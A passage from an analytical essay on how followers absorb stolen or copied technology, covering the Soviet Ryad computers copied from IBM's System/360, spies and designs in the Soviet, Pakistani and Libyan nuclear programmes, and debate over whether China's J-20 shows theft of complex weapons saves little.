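At first, the circuit diagrams in Ryad manuals were identical to the American ones. But Soviet factories had trouble making the chips, and later versions contained an extra transistor to keep part of the circuit from switching too slowly. Texas Instruments also made chips with an extra transistor, which ran almost twice as fast as its basic ones, but the Soviet chips needed it just to match the basic American speed. American manufacturers dealt with the slow switching by adding gold to a precisely chosen part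 of the chip. The CIA analysts suspected that Soviet factories couldn't do this, and judged their methods to be five to seven years behind. As with Teece's catalyst, knowing the structure was not enough, because a circuit diagram shows how parts connect but not how to make them.

The different circuits also kept Eastern Bloc engineers from reusing IBM's microcode unchanged. Most System/360 models carried out each instruction as a series of much smaller steps, and the microcode was the list of those steps, held in permanent memory. Microcode depends on timing. For example, the microcode for addition might fetch a number from memory and add it four steps later, because on IBM's machine the number has always arrived by then. If the copy's memory takes six steps, the machine will add whatever value is in the number's place.

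Ryad's circuits ran at different speeds from IBM's, which made IBM's microcode "practically useless", in the words of the CIA assessment. Some evidence suggests that the Soviets tried to use it anyway in the ES-1020, and this may be why the first ones failed. Engineers then had to write new microcode for each model to produce the same results as IBM's. They didn't fully succeed with the ES-1020, since Hungarian users couldn't get a System/360 program to run on it.

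Some Soviet factories couldn't make full use of a complete foreign production line. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) describes a plant in Yerevan that a Japanese company equipped to make plated-wire memory, which stores data in a magnetic film on wires. The company handed over the plant with extensive documentation in December 1976, the same year it gave up plated-wire memory itself. The plant could in theory produce 120 million bits of memory a year, but it made fewer than eight million in its first 18 months. The analysts heard that the cause was the poor quality of Soviet metals, not the Japanese equipment.

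### The operating system

An operating system manages a computer's memory, disks and other programs, and IBM's were among the largest pieces of software anyone had written. Western experts cited by the CIA judged that the Soviets and their allies took about as long to duplicate these systems as IBM had taken to write them. The Soviets had expected to save a great deal of time, because IBM supplied much of the code openly and they could get it legally.

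This result is striking because the follower had the code, while the imitators in Mansfield's sample had to work out much more for themselves and were still quicker than the innovators on average. However, the assessment doesn't give start and end dates for either side, so it is an expert judgement rather than a measurement.

The analysts suggested several reasons for the delay. Small differences between the Ryad and IBM hardware caused countless problems that programmers had to find and correct. Managers struggled to motivate young programmers to adapt American software and translate its documentation. Few Soviet programmers had experience combining the parts of a large system and testing them together, which is hard to learn from books. Within a year or two of the first delivery of the System/360's software, Soviet specialists had studied it thoroughly and understood it at least on the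 surface, but the analysts thought that adapting it in enough depth for Ryad took more work.

The finished systems had all the main features of IBM's. They also kept IBM's commands and messages in English, so some Soviet operators worked with a dictionary beside them. By 1980 the Soviets had made no significant improvements to the software. The analysts blamed this partly on a shortage of good programmers and partly on a poor understanding of why IBM had structured its systems as it had.

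Customers often got little out of the machines. In 1977 the CIA reported that Soviet computers ran for 11 or 12 hours a day, while Western firms thought 16 to 18 hours necessary to justify the cost. The Soviet computers also needed two and a half to three times as many people to operate them as Western ones did.

### The ES-1050 and the ES-1040

The ES-1050, one of the largest Ryad models, shows how a leader's publications can mislead a follower. Its designers mounted the chips on circuit boards with 12 layers of wiring, while American designers typically used no more than four for a similar number of such components. Western technical journals had published many articles praising multilayer boards. American engineers had since grown less enthusiastic because too many came out faulty, but the Soviets may not have noticed.

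A fault in any layer can ruin the whole board. If, as a hypothetical example, each layer had a 95% chance of being good, about 81% of four-layer boards would work but only 54% of 12-layer boards. Engineers are more likely to write articles about a promising method than about abandoning it. An American designer could have learned from colleagues or suppliers that the method had been abandoned, much as the laser builders Collins studied learned from one another.

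Besides the problems with its boards, the ES-1050 overheated. The Soviets used a type of chip that was fast but ran extremely hot, probably because they couldn't make cooler chips that were fast enough. Even with these chips, the ES-1050 was much slower than any American computer that used the same type, and some customers' machines reportedly stood idle for long periods after installation. An even larger model, the ES-1060, also overheated, and the Soviets had to postpone it until the next generation of Ryad.

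East Germany's ES-1040 was far more successful. It ran an unmodified IBM operating system, and application programs ran on it without problems. It was somewhat faster than the closest IBM model, the 360/50. An American manufacturer examined one and considered it highly reliable.

The CIA estimated in 1977 that the East Germans had spent at least 7,000 man-years of scientific and engineering work getting the ES-1040 to the production prototype stage, including taking IBM parts apart and measuring them. The agency thought then that they had aimed at complete duplication. But when its analysts examined a circuit board from the machine for the 1980 assessment, the board didn't seem to be a copy of any Western one. The processor also combined features that IBM had never put together in one model. The East Germans had evidently understood IBM's design well enough to depart from it without losing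 compatibility.

The analysts attributed East Germany's success to its experience of high-quality manufacturing and its access to Western technology, particularly in West Germany, where it also had many spies. This is plausible, but they already knew that East Germany had succeeded. An observer before 1969 would have had less reason to expect success, because the R-21, an earlier East German computer based on the System/360's design, had failed because its components weren't good enough. The engineers may have learned a lot from that failure, and by the 1970s they could get better chips. Low output remained a weakness, with East Germany making only about 100 ES-1040s a year by the end of 1975.

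### Whether the lag grew

Estimates of how far Ryad was behind IBM range from seven years to twelve, mainly because the CIA's analysts compared different things.

| Assessment | What the analysts compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| CIA, 1977 | Overall mastery of computers | About 10 years |
| CIA, 1980 | General-purpose computers in the mid-1970s | About 7 years |
| CIA, 1985 | First deliveries of the first two Ryad generations | 7 to 8 years |
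| CIA, 1985 | The same, allowing for quantity, quality and value for money | 11 to 12 years |

In 1980 the analysts predicted that the lag would grow to 15 years or more, and that in the late 1980s the Soviet bloc would be using computers comparable to Western models of the early 1970s. The bloc had invested heavily in Ryad factories, programs and training, and would need about seven years to recover the cost. IBM was also moving more of its operating system into proprietary microcode, where outsiders couldn't easily read it. The analysts expected the Soviets to respond by spying on IBM itself.

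The figures for first deliveries do not show such an increase. Ryad-2, modelled on IBM's next family, the System/370, reached customers in the late 1970s, about as far behind its IBM counterpart as the first generation had been. By late 1984, open publications suggested that the Soviets were using most of the system software IBM had released before 1978. That also points to a lag of around seven years, although one major IBM operating system was missing.

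The analysts nevertheless expected the American lead to grow slightly during the rest of the 1980s. Their evidence ends in November 1984, too early to test that forecast. The gap in capability could also have grown while the lag in years stayed steady, if IBM's machines were improving by more each year.

### The dispute over Soviet designs

Critics of Ryad believe that the Soviet Union gave up a promising tradition of its own to copy IBM. Their best example is the BESM-6, a fast scientific computer from Lebedev's institute that the state accepted in 1967. *A Tale of the Mirror World* treats it as the peak of Soviet originality in hardware, in contrast to Ryad's "culture of copying", and says that the fastest American computers were only a little over twice as fast. Goodman, however, considers the BESM-6 comparable in processor speed to one American scientific computer, the CDC 3600, but much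 less powerful than that machine's successor, the CDC 6600. He points out that slow memory and unreliable disks, tapes and printers held it back. The factories built only about 350 in some 20 years.

Lebedev himself made a more specific objection in comments he wrote for Levin in 1967. He saw no advantage in compatibility between large and small computers, because they would solve different kinds of problems and nobody would need to move a program from one to the other. The popularity of the System/360 suggests that he was wrong about business users. But he also wanted more minicomputers, and he seems to have been right about that. Levin concedes that networks combining minicomputers with larger Ryad machines worked better than the cumbersome ones the project had favoured, and that his former institute had shown no interest in them.

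Levin still defends the choice of IBM. He rejects the charge of "direct copying", saying that Soviet engineers designed their own circuits and copied only the structure needed to make programs compatible. He also argues that nobody in the country had seriously attempted an original operating system or database of the kind ordinary users needed. IBM's software filled that gap, and programmers borrowed some of its features for the BESM-6. Levin had a reputation to defend as one of Ryad's chief designers, but he admits that the machines were unreliable and that the organisations involved coordinated badly.

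Goodman, who had no such stake, also thought Ryad was a real improvement for users. Before it, card readers jammed so often that they might be out of action half the time, and magnetic tapes were so unreliable that users went through backup copies "like chain smokers". Ryad's equipment was slow by Western standards, but it was the first Soviet computer system to offer its customers a little convenience.

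Soviet designers continued to develop their own military, industrial and scientific machines alongside Ryad, which in 1975 accounted for less than a fifth of the value of Soviet computer production. Lebedev's institute went on to develop the Elbrus-1, which was structured like an American Burroughs computer but was much more ambitious, with up to ten processors working at once. However, almost all the Elbrus-1s that one CIA source knew of had a single processor, and the analysts suspected that the institute couldn't get the operating system to manage more than two. The institute's hardware designers had clearly not lost their skill, and the weakness in software was older than Ryad.

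The critics have a stronger case about the programmers. The project employed many young graduates to adapt a system whose design they had little chance to question, and it committed the bloc to following IBM's later choices. A country that does this for long enough risks a form of lockout from original software design. Levin also complains that the daily problems of mass production often pushed aside work on the fastest computers. But nobody has shown that the same programmers would have written a good operating system of their own if their managers had let them.

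Licensing a foreign design was probably a more realistic alternative to copying IBM than developing a purely Soviet family of computers. Poland was already building a successful line, the ODRA, under a British licence, and would have preferred to continue with it. According to the CIA's 1977 report, Soviet pressure on Poland to take a larger part in Ryad was reducing its chances of selling the ODRA to its neighbours. A licence for the ICL or Siemens machines might have brought the Soviets help from the original engineers as well as documents. But Levin notes that both companies later fell further behind IBM, so the Soviets would have been following a weaker company.

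## Nuclear secrets in the Soviet Union, Pakistan and Libya

The Soviet engineers who copied IBM's computers could buy some of the manuals in bookshops, but the physicists who built the first Soviet atomic bomb relied on spies for American documents. Pakistan's bomb programme used designs that one of its citizens had taken from the Netherlands, and Libya later bought a version of the same designs from him. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949 and Pakistan did so in 1998. Libya gave up its programme in 2003, having achieved very little with the money it spent.

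A nuclear weapon needs a design and fuel. The fuel is either plutonium, which comes from reactors, or enriched uranium, which most recent programmes have tried to make with gas centrifuges. Producing either fuel takes mines, factories and a great many workers, which spies can't supply.

### What Soviet spies supplied

The Soviet Union had strong nuclear physicists before it had any stolen secrets to give them. David Holloway, the Stanford historian who wrote *Stalin and the Bomb*, describes their work in the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018). By 1941, the Soviet physicists Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton had calculated that a bomb would need only a small amount of nuclear material. Two refugee physicists in Britain had reached a similar conclusion in 1940, and both pairs had built on the same published paper. The German invasion in June 1941 stopped the Soviet work.

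That October, a spy in London sent Moscow a secret British report explaining why a bomb was feasible. Nobody acted on it for about a year. The German army was approaching Moscow, and Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trap because his British agents' information seemed too good. When Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who would lead the project, saw the report in late 1942, he could tell that very good physicists had written it. He told the government that a bomb was much more feasible than Soviet scientists had thought. The Soviet Union could not take Cohen and Levinthal's first step, recognising the value of outside knowledge, until someone with the right background read the report.

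The most useful information came from Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who joined the Los Alamos laboratory in 1944. He supplied facts about plutonium that Soviet physicists couldn't check because they had no samples, and a detailed description of the bomb that the Americans later dropped on Nagasaki. Khariton told Holloway that he and Kurchatov decided to copy this design because they were under pressure to work quickly.

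Kurchatov couldn't tell most of his colleagues where his information came from. According to Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), an article about Holloway's book, he proposed promising lines of research and raised ideas in meetings and seminars. He became known for his remarkable scientific intuition. The other physicists had to work everything out again for themselves, which must have taken extra time, but it also meant they understood the results and could catch errors in the stolen material.

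### Why the first test came only in 1949

Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin made the bomb the country's highest priority. Kurchatov's first target date was 1947, so the test in August 1949 was behind schedule, although it shocked the Americans by coming so early.

Most of the work lay outside physics. Early in 1945 the Soviet project had perhaps 1,000 people. By 1951, according to the official figures that Holloway cites, it had more than 600,000. About half were prospecting for uranium or mining it, another 200,000 or so worked in construction, and only about 100,000 worked in the weapons laboratory and the plants that made the fuel. Many of the labourers were prisoners.

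In August 1945 the Soviet Union didn't know where it would get its uranium. *How Long Until Armageddon?*, by the historian Gordin, explains that General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, had secretly secured 97% of the world's known supply. Soviet physicists searching occupied Germany found 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a small town, and Kurchatov said this saved a year on his first experimental reactor. In 1946 the Soviets discovered large deposits in their zone of Germany, which supplied much of the early project's uranium. The experimental reactor started that December. But engineers had trouble making plutonium, and according to the Nuclear Museum, their first production reactor didn't work satisfactorily until the autumn of 1948. They had no highly enriched uranium until 1951.

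The Soviets also took about 200 specialists from Germany. One was Nikolaus Riehl, the key figure at a plant near Berlin that had produced uranium metal for Germany's own nuclear project. Groves had the plant bombed to keep the Soviets from using it. This destroyed a complementary input, but Riehl took his tacit knowledge to the Soviet Union and helped to set up a new plant there. After the 1949 test he became the only German to receive the country's highest civilian honour.

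### How much time the spies saved

Carnegie Quarterly reports that, on the best estimates, the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence about the American one, which would mean the spies saved it two or three years. The Federation of American Scientists mentions estimates of about two years.

A forecast from 1946 agrees well with the historians' estimate, but this is only weak support because other forecasts from the time varied widely. The physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz considered several countries' incentives, scientific talent, technology and access to uranium, and concluded that another country could have a bomb in about five years, or around 1951. Gordin points out that American forecasters didn't explicitly allow for Soviet spying, so this was in effect a forecast for a country working without stolen secrets. Groves, however, had suggested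 anything from five to 20 years, and in 1948 the CIA thought mid-1953 most likely.

It's also unclear how a stolen bomb design alone could have saved so much time. Suppose the fuel was going to be ready in 1949 whatever the spies did, and Soviet physicists could have finished their own design in 1948. The stolen design would then have saved no time, because the bomb would still have had to wait for the fuel. Gordin concludes that the uranium shortage and the ruined state of heavy industry slowed the Soviets most. If the spies did save two years, much of the saving probably came from knowing early which ways of making fuel were worth pursuing. Kurchatov wrote that the intelligence let his scientists bypass many laborious stages of the work.

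Historians may still revise their view of what the spies supplied. The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Project* (2019) reports that John Earl Haynes and Harvey Klehr had identified another spy, Seborer, but were waiting for the American government to release files on what he did. However, more information about the bomb's design would not have given the Soviets more uranium.

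The hydrogen bomb allows a comparison within the same country. In 1948 Fuchs gave the Soviets an early American concept for one, and they set up two groups to study the problem. Zeldovich's group received the stolen material, but the group that included Andrei Sakharov did not. The Americans later abandoned the concept Fuchs described, and the first hydrogen bomb the Soviets tested, in August 1953, used Sakharov's design. Two groups are too few to prove anything, but by then Soviet physicists clearly didn't need stolen designs to make progress.

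### Pakistan and the engineer from Urenco

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands for a subcontractor of Urenco, a European consortium that enriches uranium for power stations. He went home in 1975 with plans for a Urenco centrifuge. Pakistan gained a skilled person as well as documents, which should be the best kind of transfer.

The political scientist Montgomery argues in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* that Pakistan got much less than this suggests. Urenco had given up on the design before Khan stole it. The plans were incomplete and partly wrong, and they didn't explain why the designers had chosen particular materials and dimensions. Khan presumably couldn't explain all of these choices either. Unlike Riehl, who had run the process that the Soviets wanted, Khan had worked around a machine that other people had developed.

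Pakistani engineers had been planning a simpler centrifuge. When the programme dropped it for Khan's design, they had to change all their enrichment plans. Pakistani industry also had difficulty making the parts, so Khan built a network of foreign suppliers. The uranium programme competed with a separate plutonium programme, and almost nobody supervised Khan.

Khan's experience determined which machine Pakistan built, and the country bought some of the components its factories couldn't make. The scientists he recruited still had to correct and complete the plans, work that is easy to overlook because Khan is famous as the father of the Pakistani bomb.

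Montgomery cites an estimate by R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT, that Pakistan took six years to complete its centrifuge design. Countries that developed basic centrifuges themselves took two years on average. The comparison suggests, but doesn't prove, that the theft slowed Pakistan down. Khan's machine was more complicated than the basic ones, so it would have taken longer anywhere. Some of the other countries also had much better factories, so Pakistan might have needed more than two years even for a basic centrifuge.

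### How outside help can slow a programme

Pakistan's experience is part of Montgomery's broader argument that outside help can delay a nuclear programme. Help can tempt a government to drop a modest design its own engineers could have managed for an advanced one they can't. A government that buys parts may put off learning to make them, and then has to stop work when the supplier stops selling. Buying parts also makes a programme easier to detect. Khan's customers all needed the same ones, so intelligence agencies learned what to look for. By 2000 American and British agencies knew that he was supplying Libya, and in 2003 they tracked a shipment from the factory and had the ship carrying it, the *BBC China*, intercepted.

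Montgomery adds that the governments that seek help are often those least able to use it. This is probably true, but it weakens the rest of his argument. If governments with weak programmes are the ones that seek help, their programmes will tend to be slow whether or not the help does any harm.

*Spreading Temptation*, a statistical study in the journal International Security, suggests the opposite. It examines more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000, and finds that countries that received peaceful nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes and more likely to succeed, especially if they faced security threats. Selection could affect this result too, since a government that already wants a bomb has a reason to ask for a civilian reactor. But civilian agreements can also provide years of open training, which Khan's customers didn't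 get. Both findings can be true if help that includes instruction speeds up a programme, while help that consists mostly of plans and parts slows it down.

### Kemp's case against the technical barrier

Kemp doubts that a lack of know-how holds many countries back. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), he argues that nearly any state could now build a basic centrifuge of the kind developed in the 1960s, without foreign help or export-controlled materials. He bases this on the history of centrifuge work in twenty countries and on declassified British and American studies. He counts 14 countries that acquired centrifuges with minimal staff and equipment, according to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014).

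This is a serious objection to the emphasis MacKenzie and Spinardi, among others, place on tacit knowledge. If small teams could do the job in about two years without an experienced teacher, their lack of tacit knowledge did not delay them long, at least for this machine.

Kemp also explains why the delay has shrunk. Centrifuge work once required the most advanced tools available, but according to *3 Questions*, an MIT News interview with him, improvements in ordinary engineering removed this barrier in the 1970s and 1980s. The requirements for a basic weapon have stayed the same. In the Nelson-Phelps model, a follower catches up completely only when the frontier stops moving, as it has for a government content with an old design. Kemp's evidence is therefore a weak guide to technologies that the leader is still improving quickly.

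Kemp and Montgomery agree more than they first appear to. Both think a simple local design can beat a sophisticated stolen one, and Montgomery relies on Kemp's figures for this point. Kemp makes an exception for states that don't know how to run a research programme, and he names Libya, and possibly Iraq, as countries held back by their own institutions.

### Libya

Khan's network sold Libya centrifuge parts, plans for making more of them and drawings of a nuclear weapon. Some of the parts Khan supplied to his customers were used or broken, and the plans had the same gaps as Pakistan's. Khan said that the Libyans and Iranians "didn't have the required infrastructure, the trained manpower or technical know-how". When Libya renounced its programme in December 2003, after negotiating with Britain and the United States, it was far from making fuel for a bomb. Montgomery even calls its programme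 nonexistent.

Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist at the University of Oslo, blames Libya's failure on the weakness of its state. In *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb*, published by War on the Rocks, she argues that dictators such as Muammar Gaddafi and Iraq's Saddam Hussein weaken formal institutions so that nobody else can gain power. This helps them stay in office but leaves the state unable to plan, carry out and review a complicated project. The leader may hear that everything is going well when nothing works. Libyan scientists tried to produce centrifuges throughout the 1980s, with "zero results".

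The failure of review seems especially important because engineers can't learn from failures that everyone has a reason to hide. Stalin's scientists had reason to fear failure too, but Beria checked their work obsessively. The physicist Pyotr Kapitsa complained that Beria was like a conductor who couldn't read the score. Beria made up for this by finding people who understood the science. Minutes after the 1949 test, he asked a physicist who had watched American tests in 1946 whether the explosion had looked the same.

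Iraq's nuclear programme was on the verge of a breakthrough when the Gulf War interrupted it in 1991, according to the Wilson Center's *Giving Up on the Bomb*. Braut-Hegghammer attributes the difference between Iraq and Libya to how their leaders treated the state. According to the summary in CISAC's *Why some dictators get nuclear weapons*, Saddam divided Iraq's into competing parts, while Gaddafi dismantled Libya's in pursuit of a "stateless state". Both were dictators, so the form of government can't account for the difference. However, she knew how both programmes had ended when she studied them, and it would be easy to find weak institutions in any state whose programme had failed.

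### Motive, money and sanctions

Money doesn't explain why the Soviet Union succeeded and Libya failed. The Soviet economy was in ruins in 1945, while *Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer*, Asmussen's review of Braut-Hegghammer's book, describes the Libyan and Iraqi programmes as well financed.

Motive could explain a good deal. Stalin told Kurchatov to ask for whatever he liked, and Pakistan's rival India had tested a nuclear device in 1974. Montgomery suggests that Gaddafi may have wanted his programme at least partly as a bargaining chip, which would have given him less reason to make it work. In *Why some dictators are more likely to get nuclear weapons*, Braut-Hegghammer accepts that determination varies too, and warns that other dictators may want the bomb more than Saddam and Gaddafi did.

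Foreign opposition also affected the programmes differently. The Soviets overcame American control of uranium by finding their own, whereas Libya depended on a network that its opponents had infiltrated. Pakistan took six years to complete its centrifuge, so Libya might have made more progress with Khan's parts had it continued. The quality of the help varied too. Fuchs described a bomb that worked, while Khan sold incomplete plans for a centrifuge that Urenco had abandoned.

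Absorptive capacity still seems to have mattered, because some of the evidence for it predates the outside help. Zeldovich and Khariton did their calculations before the British report reached Moscow, and Libya had worked on centrifuges for a decade without success before it received supplies from Khan's network. An observer who knew only these facts would have expected the Soviets to make much better use of foreign secrets than the Libyans.

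Comparing Khan's customers controls for some of the differences in what they received. North Korea chose the better of his centrifuge designs and soon made the parts itself, probably by 2009. Iran knew its first centrifuge was poor, but didn't test one based on a new design until 2009. North Korea's first nuclear test, in 2006, used plutonium, so Khan's network didn't make it happen sooner. North Korea's leaders were also exceptionally determined to get a bomb, so it's hard to attribute their success with centrifuges to skill alone. A government that badly wants a weapon will spend years training people to build it, so its absorptive capacity results partly from its motive.

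## Whether growing complexity has made theft less useful

Kemp argued that a basic centrifuge has become easier to build because ordinary engineering has caught up with it. Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue by contrast that frontier weapons such as modern fighters and submarines are so complex that copying them takes far more skill than copying the best weapons did before the First World War, so stolen designs save less time and money. If they are right, Gerschenkron's advantages of backwardness have shrunk, at least for weapons, and Chinese hackers have done less damage than many American officials fear.

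### More parts and more ways to conflict

Gilli and Gilli's first premise is that weapons contain far more interacting parts than they used to. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. Software grew even faster, from 1,000 lines of code in the F-4 fighter of 1958 to 1.7 million in the F-22 and 5.6 million in the F-35.

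The number of possible conflicts between parts grows faster than the number of parts. A machine with n parts has n(n − 1)/2 pairs that could conflict, so 500 parts make about 125,000 pairs and 300,000 parts make about 45 billion. Multiplying the number of parts by 600 therefore multiplies the number of pairs by about 360,000.

Gilli and Gilli call the growth in conflicts exponential, which is too strong. The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of parts, and engineers try to keep most parts from affecting one another. If each part affected only ten others, 600 times as many parts would mean only 600 times as many interactions. But Gilli and Gilli reply that engineers can't divide a modern fighter neatly into independent modules. For example, the shape that hid the F-117, an early American stealth aircraft, from radar also made it so unstable that it couldn't taxi straight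 without corrective software.

This dependence between parts supports their argument better than the number of parts does. The Soviets counted about 105,000 parts in the B-29 and still had their copy fully operational within about four years.

### Small errors

The second premise is that tiny mistakes can ruin a modern weapon. Three screw heads that stick out by less than an eighth of an inch can make a stealth aircraft visible to radar. In a jet engine, a difference of a tenth of a millimetre in the gap around a rotating part can matter. In Gady's interview *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way to Military-Technological Superiority* (2019), Mauro Gilli adds that even a perfect component may corrode because of the metal next to it. He also warns that stolen designs may be out of date or leave out how to make the materials.

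The laser builders Collins studied had similar trouble with a wire that was too long. A fighter has many more such details, and each test costs far more. Engineers on the F-117 estimated that the last 10% of the work accounted for 40% of the cost. In *Is China's Cyberespionage a Military Game-Changer?* (The Washington Post, 2019), Gilli and Gilli conclude that stolen information helps most when a country is "almost there" and has only one or a few problems left.

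This fits Glitz and Meyersson's finding that stolen information helped East German industries more when they were closer to West Germany's technological frontier. It also means Gilli and Gilli's reassuring conclusion may not hold for long, because a follower that keeps improving will get more out of each theft.

### Know-how that belongs to an organisation

The third premise is that the necessary know-how is spread across a large organisation and is specific to one product. About fifty engineers designed the F-117, but more than 6,000 worked on the F-35, so a defector from the F-35 project could bring only a small part of the know-how needed to copy the plane.

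Experience in other industries also helps less than it once did. During the First World War, Rolls-Royce was delivering reliable aircraft engines within a year of starting to make them, because building cars had taught it much of what it needed to know. Military engines now require machine tools more precise than any commercial company needs. Japan led the world in much high technology in the 1980s and had worked with the United States on weapons for decades. Yet its F-2 fighter, based on the American F-16, was no better than the F-16C and cost at least twice as much to produce.

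Even the original maker can lose this kind of knowledge. In the 1990s the United States tried to reproduce Fogbank, a material it had made for nuclear warheads in the 1980s. It had kept few records, and almost everyone who knew the process had left. The work took at least ten years, and Gilli and Gilli put its cost at $69 million in one account and more than $90 million in another. MacKenzie and Spinardi had warned that such skills could be lost, though the United States did recover this one.

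Gilli and Gilli quote a different view from the political scientist Michael Horowitz, who warned that growing links with commercial industry could make military technology increasingly "lootable", so that armed forces could quickly copy one another's systems. Horowitz and Shahryar Pasandideh responded to the article in the same journal, and *Correspondence* (2019) contains the exchange. Horowitz's warning seems most plausible for weapons assembled largely from commercial electronics and least plausible for stealth coatings and fighter engines, which have few or no civilian equivalents.

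Robert Farley, who writes about military technology, raised another objection in The Diplomat. He thinks lawful trade, in which the seller often helps the buyer set up production, may spread military technology more effectively than hacking. A seller can provide much of the know-how that Gilli and Gilli say a thief can't get. Evidence from the Chinese steel plants supports his view, since those that received instructors did much better than those that received only machines.

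But lawful help has limits too. Russia licensed China to build the Su-27 fighter, and Russian experts trained Chinese workers to assemble it and make some of the key materials. In 2004 China broke the agreement, and it then produced its own version, the J-11. At one point the J-11's Chinese engines reportedly needed an overhaul every 30 hours of flight, while the Su-27's ran for 400 hours between overhauls. Evidently the Chinese either had not been taught how to make a durable engine or had not learned how.

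### Germany and HMS Dreadnought

Gilli and Gilli compare two rising powers to show that imitation has become harder. In 1906 Britain commissioned HMS Dreadnought, a battleship so much faster and more heavily armed than its predecessors that it made them obsolete. Germany had bought most of its warships from Britain until 1876 and had little more than a decade of experience building advanced ones. Its navy had known since 1903 that others were considering a battleship armed mainly with big guns, but its shipyards kept working on older designs until late 1905. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the navy, had also obstructed research on turbines.

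Even so, Gilli and Gilli estimate that Germany matched the Dreadnought in three to five years. By 1910–11, German companies without foreign partners were making modern turbines. Six-inch armour from the German firm Krupp was about as effective as eight-inch armour from a British manufacturer. The German navy bought one of the best British rangefinders to compare with its own new system, and the two performed similarly. According to figures they cite, 2.45% of British shells and 2.3% of German shells hit their targets at the Battle of Jutland in 1916. Hit rates also depend on training and weather, so the turbines and armour are better evidence that Germany had caught up.

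Farley objects that the Dreadnought was easy to copy. Its designers mostly rearranged existing technologies, and Japan and the United States had thought of an all-big-gun ship first but built theirs more slowly. He suggests that precision-guided weapons are a closer modern equivalent, and China seems to have mastered those better than stealth. He adds that many industrialised countries can make cruise and ballistic missiles if they choose to.

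Gilli and Gilli answered Farley in *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology*, published in The Diplomat. They argue that the Dreadnought was the most complex weapon of its day and that some of its technology was still new, such as steam turbines, which reached warships only in the late 1890s. The F-22 also improved on existing technologies, such as the stealth of the F-117. This is a reasonable defence of the comparison, but it doesn't answer Farley's point about missiles. Their argument therefore applies only to the most complex weapons of each period.

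The comparison has two further problems. Gilli and Gilli say that Germany had little absorptive capacity in 1906, but they also credit its success to Krupp's steel and to a chemical industry better than Britain's. Germany was also already close to the frontier in the industries it needed, while China in the 1990s was decades behind in combat aircraft and would probably have taken longer to catch up even if fighters had been simpler.

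Germany also made little use of British secrets. Its case shows how quickly a strong industrial country could build an equivalent of a rival's best weapon, but it is not evidence that theft was once more useful.

### China and the F-22

The United States put the F-22 stealth fighter into service in 2005, about twenty years after the project began. China started work on its own stealth fighter in the late 1990s, when it had experience producing only Soviet-designed combat aircraft from the 1950s and 1960s.

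China had a great deal of foreign help. According to Gilli and Gilli, Chinese hackers broke into Pentagon servers in 2007, 2009 and 2011 and took about 50 terabytes of data, including designs of American stealth fighters. China also obtained an F-117 that had crashed in Serbia in 1999, recruited former employees of Western aerospace organisations, and bought foreign engines and radars to study.

The resulting fighter, the J-20, entered service in autumn 2017. Gilli and Gilli judged it inferior to the F-22, above all because of its engines. The F-22 can fly faster than sound without using its afterburners, which burn a lot of fuel, and can swivel its exhaust nozzles to turn more sharply. The J-20's early engines could do neither. China spent about $22 billion on developing fighter engines between 2010 and 2015, but the engine it intended for the J-20 exploded during a ground test in 2015.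 In November 2018, three of the four J-20s that performed at a Chinese air show had Russian engines.

Gilli and Gilli use this history to answer the objection they hear most often, that a government determined to have a weapon will get it. China clearly wanted the engine and paid for it, but the money could not make up for the years of practice it lacked. Determination did achieve a great deal in the Soviet bomb and bomber programmes, but Gilli and Gilli think this was possible only because the technology was simpler then.

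### How much time and money China saved

The J-20 took about twenty years from launch to service, roughly as long as the F-22. Gilli and Gilli also cite an estimate that each J-20 cost $100 million to $120 million, against $143 million for an F-22, and conclude that imitation saved 14 to 20%. The prices they cite imply a saving of 16 to 30%. According to the published summary of their article, imitation "no longer saves time or money", a stronger claim than either range supports.

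Unit prices are a poor measure of how much money theft saves. A stolen design should mostly reduce the cost of research and development, but the price of each finished aircraft also depends on wages, the number built and the quality of the equipment. The Chinese price is also an outside estimate.

The comparison of development times has a similar weakness. The F-22's makers began as the world's leading builders of stealth aircraft, whereas China began with copies of old Soviet fighters. Measuring how much time the stolen designs saved would require knowing how long China would have taken without them. If it would have taken 25 years, theft saved about five years, even though the J-20 took as long as the F-22.

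### How good a copy has to be

A country that copies a weapon may not need to match the original. For example, a flawed copy of a stealth fighter can still be much harder to detect than an ordinary fighter, because the distance at which a radar detects an aircraft grows only with the fourth root of its radar cross-section, a measure of how strongly it reflects radar. If a radar can detect an ordinary fighter at 200 km, it will detect a stealth fighter with one ten-thousandth of the cross-section at 20 km, and a copy with ten times the stealth fighter's cross-section at about 36 km.

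In this invented example, the copy keeps most of the benefit against an air-defence radar. But in a duel between the two stealth aircraft, the original detects the copy at 36 km, while the copy can't detect the original until 20 km, which could decide the fight. Gilli and Gilli have such contests in mind in the second part of *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology*, when they argue that second best may be worth comparatively little. They think China wanted to compete directly with American fighters, because the J-20 has no cannon for short-range combat and its engines are too weak for the sharp turns such combat requires.

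Those features are also consistent with a different purpose. National Security Journal's *China's J-20 Stealth Fighter Explained in 3 Words*, an undated commentary, describes the J-20's main task as destroying the tankers and radar aircraft that American fighters depend on. An aircraft built for that task would need range, stealth and good missiles more than a cannon.

China can also threaten expensive American weapons without copying them. Gady objected that a long-range anti-ship missile costs at most a little over $1 million, while the newest American aircraft carrier cost more than $13 billion. Mauro Gilli agreed that the objection was valid but replied that China was also building carriers, fighters and submarines, so it evidently didn't consider missiles sufficient. That is a fair point about China's ambitions, but a smaller country might be satisfied with the missiles.

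### What has happened since

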